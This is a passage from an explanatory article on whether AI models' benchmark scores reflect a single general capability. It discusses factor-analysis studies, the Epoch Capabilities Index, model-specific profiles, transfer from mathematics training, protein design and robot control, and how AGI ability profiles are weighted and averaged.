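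Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested that idea on a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard. These are the most recent data in any of these studies, although they predate GPT-6 Astra. Zhu asked whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that academic tests miss. Four of the 12 benchmarks were of this kind, including GDPval, in which judges compare professional work, and a test of banking tasks. The table had 96 complete rows covering 89 models, with each row showing one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu chose four hypotheses, and the criteria for success for each, before collecting the data.

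The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Like Kearns's 72%, this figure excludes the variance unique to each benchmark. A single factor would account for all of the shared variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to calculate the figure, although the rule chosen in advance supported only one.

After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the largest factor's share of the shared variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points, so the paper counts this hypothesis as a failure. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice the estimate. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2%. We can't say exactly how much of the factor comes from time, but the factor still accounted for more than half of the shared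 variance in both versions.

Zhu treated much of this component as real improvement, since newer models have better data and training methods. Adjusting for it is still useful because a buyer usually chooses between models available at the same time, and progress over several years doesn't help distinguish them.

#### Predicting a hidden benchmark

The benchmarks based on work did not form a separate factor under Zhu's rule. But in a second kind of test, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, first with a simple average and then with three factors. If a single ability explained everything the benchmarks had in common, the extra factors should not have improved the predictions.

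The three factors predicted the hidden scores a little better than the average did. On the four work benchmarks, they explained 80.8% of the variance, compared with 77.1% for the average. The reduction in error was small but statistically clear, and the academic benchmarks showed a similar improvement. Using five factors improved the predictions further.

Several factors could be more useful than one average, even though there was only one factor by the usual rule, because the rule tests only whether a second factor is larger than chance would produce. A factor can fail that test and still carry some information. For example, two pupils may have the same average mark while one is slightly better at languages. Their average is the best single guide to how they will do in French, but knowing which pupil is better at languages improves the guess.

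There are two reasons for caution. First, the three factors did better than the average with methods that add up weighted scores, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu gives more weight to the first result because the weighted-score methods predicted better overall. Second, some of the benchmarks are closely related. When Zhu hid one benchmark of command-line tasks, another was still among the predictors, so part of the gain may come from overlap between benchmarks. Zhu has not yet run the harder test of hiding all four work benchmarks at once.

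### Why researchers find different numbers of factors

The table compares the studies, including one by Maimon and colleagues, which Zhu says found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 | – |
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | – | 1 | 85% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of variance |
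| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 74.5% of shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 | – |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | 1 general, 6 specific | – |

The nine studies are not nine independent confirmations, because most drew on either Hugging Face or Artificial Analysis and so share many of the same models and benchmarks.

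#### The rule for keeping factors

Factor analysis can produce as many components as there are tests, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, with each test's scores scaled to have a variance of 1. Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because it accounts for more variance than a single test.

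Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when the sample is small, because chance alone produces some correlations. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 benchmarks, about 18 components would have eigenvalues above 1. Maimon and colleagues used the rule together with a target for the total variance explained. Their eight factors could be real, since 44 benchmarks cover more skills than five do, but the rule does not show that they are.

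In 1965 John Horn, who rejected *g* as the top layer of the CHC model, proposed a stricter rule than Kaiser's, called parallel analysis. Researchers generate many random tables of the same size as the real one and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random ones. In Krakauer's example of nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, enough for Kaiser's rule, but random tables reached 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one factor.

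Parallel analysis also depends on the number of models. Chance can easily produce a second eigenvalue of 1.5 with 96 models and 12 benchmarks, but it almost never produces one above 1.2 with 4,395 models and 19 tasks. A weak second factor could therefore pass the test in Kearns's data and fail it in Zhu's, even if it were equally strong in both. Other rules give different answers, and one that balances fit against complexity favoured four factors in Zhu's data.

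#### The choice of models and tests

Benchmarks correlate more strongly when the models tested differ more in general ability. Suppose two benchmarks both measure general ability, and each also measures something of its own, with a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample that runs from weak models to excellent ones, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the benchmarks would correlate at 400/425, or 0.94. Among the leading models of a single year, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 5 points, and the correlation would be 25/50, or 0.5. The general factor would look much weaker in the second group, even though the tests and the abilities they measure were the same.

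The result also depends on how researchers divide up the tests. All 19 of Kearns's tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, one of the six benchmarks used by Hardy and colleagues. Kearns found five factors within that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues gave it a single factor of its own and found that most improvement on it came from the general factor.

#### Worn-out benchmarks

Benchmarks distinguish less well between models as scores approach full marks. Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU levels off at about 94%. Once all the leading models score in the low nineties, the differences between them are mostly luck, and luck on one benchmark doesn't correlate with anything else. The general factor then shrinks, and the old benchmark may appear to measure a separate ability. Zhu cites a review of 60 benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated in this way, with older ones more likely to be.

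Very hard benchmarks can cause similar trouble. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems in Zhu's table, most models scored close to zero. When Zhu extracted three factors and adjusted for date, CritPt had the highest loading on one of them (0.99), followed by Humanity's Last Exam (0.49), a set of very difficult academic questions. This factor could be a distinct ability in physics and hard reasoning, or it could simply reflect most models' poor scores on both tests.

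### Why the factor looks stronger in AI than in people

Some of the gap between AI models and people comes from the number of tests. Krakauer used only five, and with five human tests that correlated at 0.5, the first component would explain 60% of the variance. But the correlations are also higher for AI models, averaging 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's sample of 591 models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

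Human studies usually compare people of similar ages who developed separately. AI score tables mix models from different years and of very different sizes, which is more like testing everyone from age 5 to 25 together. The general factor would also be much larger in such a group than among adults. Kearns's, Krakauer's and Zhu's adjustments each remove part of this effect, but none removes both size and date from a large sample of leading models. Zhu tried a version of this with 58 models, using training compute in place of size. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3. Many companies do not publish the figures a larger study would need.

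Language models also learn from overlapping collections of billions of pages of internet text. Each collection includes history, computer code and mathematics, so a company that gathers more text, or filters it better, can improve its model in all of these subjects at once. People also share sources of knowledge, such as schools, but what they read overlaps much less than what models are trained on.

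Another difference is that AI developers know which tests matter. They can look for training material that resembles the famous benchmarks, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. If some schools coached pupils for every part of an IQ test and others did no coaching, scores on the parts would correlate more strongly across all the pupils, even though the coaching hadn't made anyone more intelligent. The designers of new benchmarks also know what current models can do, which isn't usually a concern when psychologists test people.

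Counting near-copies as independent models makes the results look more certain than they are. According to Kearns, the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard used only 64 basic designs, and many were adjusted or merged versions of others. But copies do not always make the factor larger. In Zhu's data, the factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2% when each model was counted only once.

One factor explains 90% of the variance in models' test scores and 50% in people's. This gap mostly reflects how differently the two groups came about, and does not mean that the models are more general.

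### What a table of scores leaves out

A general factor in AI scores has the same limits as *g* in people. It cannot show whether any model has reached a human level, and it does not identify a cause. Good training data that improved several unrelated skills could produce the same correlations between scores as a single general ability.

Individual models can also have weaknesses when the factor is strong. If it accounts for 75% of the variance in each of ten benchmarks, as in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor still has about a 35% chance of scoring below average on at least one of them. This calculation uses the same assumptions as the earlier example about people.

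This matters when choosing a model. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by their general factor, after allowing for influences such as who had submitted them. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

The largest gap is in what the benchmarks don't cover. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests of reasoning, working memory and switching between rules. The models' average performance on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which fits a general factor. But scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this does not prove that the skill is separate. It does show how a factor based mainly on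 text could miss an important ability.

The memory test gave a clearer example. The models had to search a grid of boxes for hidden tokens and were shown a record of their earlier moves. In one version with pictures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1. When the researchers added a written description with no new information, it scored 0.989. GPT-5 could evidently do the task but had trouble using information given only as a picture. People in the study did about equally well with pictures and text.

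## Why AI scores rise together

The factor studies start from the scores and look for a common factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead starts by assuming that each model has a single level of capability. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses that level to predict the model's score on every benchmark. The predictions are fairly good, but they don't explain why models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming. Both skills might depend on one underlying ability, or developers might have worked hard on both.

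### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks stop being useful over time, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have taken no tests in common. Item response theory, a technique from educational testing, solves the same problem for pupils who sit different exams by estimating the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index does the same for benchmarks and models.

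Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original version. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

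Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, without using release dates or the amount of computing that went into each model. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

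On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o had 1.77. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 1/(1 + e^(−2.65)), or about 93%, for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-4o. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the predicted scores would be 65% and 5%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 8 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 60 on the hard one, so raw scores are a poor guide to how much two models differ in capability.

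For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two values are arbitrary, but a 10-point gap is supposed to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini, at 142 on the index, scored 78% on a mock American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. GPT-5 nano, at 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

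Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it a few days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2's score is 24 points above GPT-5's, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No score on the index marks human level, though. Hong also gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

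Ho and colleagues described each model with one number because that was the simplest assumption, though they don't believe one number describes a model fully. It worked better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. But their models ranged from weak to excellent, which makes any general factor look stronger, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The result also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a mathematics benchmark into two similar halves would make it count for about twice as much, without any new answers from the models.

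### The "Claudiness" component

The index's prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using principal component analysis on nearly the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave the main benchmarks similar positive weights, so it was close to an average. The second was much smaller, and only just larger than random numbers would have produced. These are its heaviest weights:

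| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
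| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first interpreted the component as a combination of strength at agent tasks (those where a model takes a series of actions) and weakness at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

Because the first component's weights are all positive, any component at right angles to it must have some negative ones. The minus signs therefore mean that Claude models did worse at videos and mathematics than their general level would suggest, not necessarily that they did badly. Many models had not taken every test, and Burnham filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which probably made the scores look more closely related than they are.

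Even so, I would not dismiss the pattern as noise because of a borderline statistical test, since the pattern matches what people already thought Anthropic was trying to build. Claude models were also relatively good at operating a computer through its screen, which requires vision, but relatively poor at videos and pictures of moving balls. A general weakness in vision would not produce that combination, but heavy training on computer use might.

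More recent models still have uneven profiles. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for particular subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from one subject's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 170. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software, at 167.

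Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using different tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the researchers called it bad at software engineering.

These differences are small next to the progress that all the models share. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software indexes are six points apart, while Fable 5.2 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six points still matter to a buyer, because on the invented benchmark above they would be roughly the difference between scoring 50% and 70%. But the subject indexes can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

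### Deep or contingent?

Burnham offers two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

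Scores could rise together even if nothing a model learned in one subject helped it in another. If several companies each divided their training budget equally between law, programming and mathematics, the companies with the most money would still have the best models in all three, and the scores would correlate almost perfectly. So the factor studies cannot show whether learning transfers between subjects, however large a factor they find.

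DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. By contrast, training language models to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to overtake specialised systems at many language tasks.

The explanations come apart once somebody changes the training or the test:

| Situation | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model on one subject | Other subjects improve | Other subjects do not improve |
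| Models take a test unlike anything in their training | Generally strong models do best | General strength is a poor guide |
| A general model competes with a specialised one | It can win without special training | It wins only if developers paid for that skill |
| Developers stop working on one skill | The skill keeps improving with the rest | The skill stops improving |

Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could have made models with a distinctive profile if developers could only raise one ability. Burnham gives more weight to companies' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be strange if training on anything improved everything. This spending is still indirect evidence. A company may pay for legal training data because nothing else improves legal work,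 or because it's quicker than waiting for the model to improve at law some other way.

In the contingent world, companies could keep raising every score for as long as they had enough data, computing power and money. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately, because raising one score would do little to raise the others, and broad progress would depend on continued investment.

### What happens when a model trains only on mathematics

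The most direct test is to train a model on one subject and see how its performance on others changes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in different ways. The model has 14 billion parameters, and its developers had not yet tuned it to answer questions.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Huan and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions, kept those with the right final answer and trained the smaller model to reproduce them. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model wrote its own solutions to the same problems and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

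The researchers then gave the models four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table gives average scores in percent. Its fine-tuning scores are for the version that did best at mathematics, which imitated the larger model's long reasoning.

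| Tests | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 in place of 51.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score. With reinforcement learning, the model also improved on both other groups of tests, although it had practised only mathematics. With fine-tuning, it improved at other reasoning but lost more than half its score on the remaining tests. The team also compared more than 20 existing models and found the same contrast across different sizes and designs. Those models differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

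#### How much really carried over

The averages exaggerate the transfer because they include the planning test. The original model scored only 10.7% on that test, and it scored over 65% after either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions can fail a test for trivial reasons, such as not giving its answer in the expected form, and almost any training might fix that. Without the planning test, the average for other reasoning rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with fine-tuning.

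Similarly, the conversation test provided most of the gain in the last group, rising from 10.0% to 28.2% with reinforcement learning, while the other three tests rose by about 4 points on average. So a gain of 26 points in mathematics came with perhaps 10 points in other reasoning and 4 elsewhere. The improvement transfers to other tasks, but it shrinks as they become less like mathematics.

The losses from fine-tuning may be exaggerated too. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up information, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Models usually answer HaluEval's questions with yes or no, so guessing should get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form. It may still have the underlying ability, though a user would find it just as unhelpful.

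#### Why the training method matters

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. A model that learns from its own answers stays fairly close to its existing behavior, while one fine-tuned to copy another model's answers may have to change a great deal, even in areas unrelated to mathematics. They measured how far each model's word choices had moved from the original model's, and the fine-tuned models had moved much further.

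Their measurements inside the model fit this explanation less well. On mathematics, reinforcement learning shifted the model's internal activity by 8.5 units on average, and fine-tuning shifted it by 19.2. On the tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though one model scored 53.2% and the other 21.1%. So the size of the internal change can't fully explain the difference in scores.

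Reinforcement learning noticeably changed the model's use of logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning changed many words unrelated to the problem. Perhaps what carried over from reinforcement learning was a habit of working in steps and questioning them, which would also help with science and programming. Such a habit would explain why the transfer was strongest for other kinds of reasoning, though the experiment doesn't prove this explanation.

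The truth seems to lie somewhere between Burnham's two worlds, at least for one fairly small model and one subject. Practising mathematics improved other abilities, which should not happen in a strictly contingent world. But two models that had become almost equally good at mathematics were far from equal at everything else, whereas in a strictly deep world they would have been almost equal there too. Larger models may transfer more, or may have less left to gain because they have already practised so much.

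Weak transfer can also add up. Suppose a developer trains a model in 20 subjects, and training in each one raises the model's score in that subject by 10 points and in every other subject by 1. If the gains add, each score rises by 29 points, 10 from training in that subject and 19 from training in the others. Transfer would then account for about two thirds of the model's progress, even though it would look minor in an experiment on a single subject. Mutualism explains the correlations between people's test scores in much the same way.

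### Tests that nobody prepared for

Burnham suggested another way to tell the worlds apart, which is to check whether the models with the most general capability also do best on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model saw in training. But he cautioned that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. He added that the benchmarks that attract attention tend to be the ones on which top models do badly, so they are not a fair sample of unfamiliar tasks.

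In July 2026 Epoch released EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience. Burnham's test depends on differences between models, so if they all do badly, the scores can't show whether the generally stronger ones have an advantage. The result therefore may not be evidence for the contingent world, even though general progress had not removed this weakness.

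Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose with general capability, as the deep explanation predicts, but developers could have trained their models on similar games.

### General models and protein design

Comparing general models with specialised systems is a harder test of the deep explanation. If one ability is enough, a general model should be able to compete with software built for a single job. Otherwise, the specialised software should stay ahead until someone trains the general model for that job.

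Protein design used to be a task for specialised systems. In 2025 OpenAI had a separate model for it, GPT-4b micro, trained on protein data enriched with information about evolution and function. In November 2026 the company reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes, and helped choose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised system, had reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report.

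So a specialist still appears to do better here, though the two teams did not run the same experiment. Success depends heavily on the target. According to a Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another. Differences in target difficulty could explain much of the gap between 10.9% and 19%.

Computer tests allow a closer comparison. In MotifBench, a model must design a protein around a given piece of structure. RFdiffusion succeeded 27.8% of the time, GPT-6.2 slightly less often, and an unreleased OpenAI model 43.7% of the time. On docking, or predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein, oaoage reports 93% for GPT-6.2 and 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. Some of these results may reflect memorised answers, and a design that succeeds on a computer can still fail in the laboratory.

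General models have clearly closed much of the gap, and at some protein tasks they are ahead. That would be strong evidence for the deep explanation if OpenAI had given them no special training in biology. But OpenAI had already built a protein model and had good reason to include similar material in its next general model. If it did, the results would fit the contingent explanation just as well, because the company would have deliberately trained the general model in that skill.

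### General models and robots

Controlling a robot is further from a language model's usual work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. A model gets five practice attempts at each task, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts at the task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored attempts.

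Because the scenes change, a model can't succeed by replaying memorised movements. What it writes during practice must also work in a new room. This tests adaptability better than most benchmarks do, although 39 failures in 100 would be far too many for a robot in a home kitchen.

The company Playground ranks language models and systems designed to control robots in a single robot index, and language models hold the top two places in its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now completes 43% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the smartest systems are the most expensive to run.

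I find this more persuasive than the protein results as evidence of transfer, because robot control has not been a main selling point of these models. It isn't proof, since their developers may have trained them on robotics without advertising it. It also doesn't require a single general ability. Language models can control a robot partly by writing programs, a skill their developers have spent enormous sums improving. The same skill helped GPT-6.2 design proteins.

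Programming may therefore play a role in AI models like the one process overlap theory gives to executive attention in people. It is one of many abilities, but a large number of tasks need it. Training it would raise scores in seemingly unrelated fields, while skills that can't be reduced to reasoning and code would lag. A possible example is predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. AlphaFold does this well after learning from a huge collection of known structures, but oaoage lists it among the GPT-6 models' weak points.

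## Scoring AI against a profile of human abilities

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them specified a definition or a test. A single score would not have shown whether they were right, because a model can be far better than people at programming but worse at counting the objects in a photograph. An ability profile scores each broad ability separately and compares it with people's, which shows where the model is weak.

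### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped put together the CHC model. The paper defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult.

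They took ten domains from the CHC model and gave each of them 10% of the total. Within a domain, the points go to narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for judging what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to rules that nobody states. A total of 100% counts as AGI. These are the scores for two OpenAI models, with each domain out of 10:

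| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
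| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models got nothing for long-term memory storage. The tasks in this domain include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a draft novel from the day before. Developers stop adjusting a model's parameters when training ends, so GPT-5 could not retain what it learned in one conversation for the next. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but think that this one needs a breakthrough. (Khoja is one of the 33 authors.)

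The other low scores have more specific causes. In memory retrieval, GPT-5 was good at producing ideas and names but scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, GPT-5 made something up more than 30% of the time. It got its 3 points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and none for the other seven speed tests, such as reacting to a sound or moving a mouse pointer.

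Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and leave graders to use the best tests available instead of setting a fixed exam. Developers therefore can't easily train a model on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to today's models. If those models still can't store new memories, they can't score more than 90%, however good they are at everything else.

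### Choosing the abilities and their weights

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of 16 broad abilities that McGrew compiled from the CHC literature. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these, including smell, touch and physical coordination, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body.

Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on having a body could reasonably give physical skill more weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor skill and the other half on all the cognitive domains together. A model that had every cognitive ability but couldn't control a body would score 50% under that rule, but could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule.

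Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting the domains equally turns intelligence into a "flat checklist". A model that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage gets 9 points towards AGI from the two domains, even though it forgets everything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth.

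According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), fixing the list in advance stops a developer from passing the test by picking the domains where a model happens to do well. But the paper points out that breadth here only means covering many domains. A model doesn't have to show that its abilities still work in conditions unlike those it trained on, which is the part of generality that Chollet cares about most.

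### How the averaging rule changes the result

Suppose one model scores 57% in all ten domains, and another scores 95% in six of them and zero in the other four. Their ordinary averages are the same:

| Rule | Ten domains at 57% | Six at 95%, four at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 57% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 57% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 57% | 0% |

The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. With an ordinary mean, extra strength in one ability, such as mathematics, can make up for the absence of another, such as memory. This can't happen if the overall score is simply the lowest of the ten.

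Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these approaches. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, at p = −1. For two scores of 90% and 10%, these means are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence.

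| Model | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary mean as 58%, but the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish add up to 57%.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. With a thousandth instead, the geometric mean would double to about 31%, and the coherence score would rise from 24% to about 29%. No memory test could distinguish a thousandth from a millionth, so part of the result depends on Fourati's choice of number rather than on GPT-5's performance.

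The measure is also very sensitive to that domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a 30% score in memory storage. Its ordinary mean would be only 3 points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's.

How the domains are divided can affect the score more than the model's abilities do. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for long-term memory and had no zeros. Its ordinary mean over the nine resulting domains would have been 61%, and its geometric mean about 54%.

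Fourati supports the coherence score by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The better argument for a strict rule is that some work needs several abilities at once. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't manage a six-month project, however good it is at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that a model could score 90% on their own total and still be badly impaired by "amnesia". But a strict rule gives absurd results for people. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero.

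Which weaknesses matter depends on what the system is for, so no formula can determine them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and the profile is more useful for most purposes.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has proposed two ways to compare AI with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rated performance and generality separately. Their performance levels, apart from a level zero for software with no AI, are:

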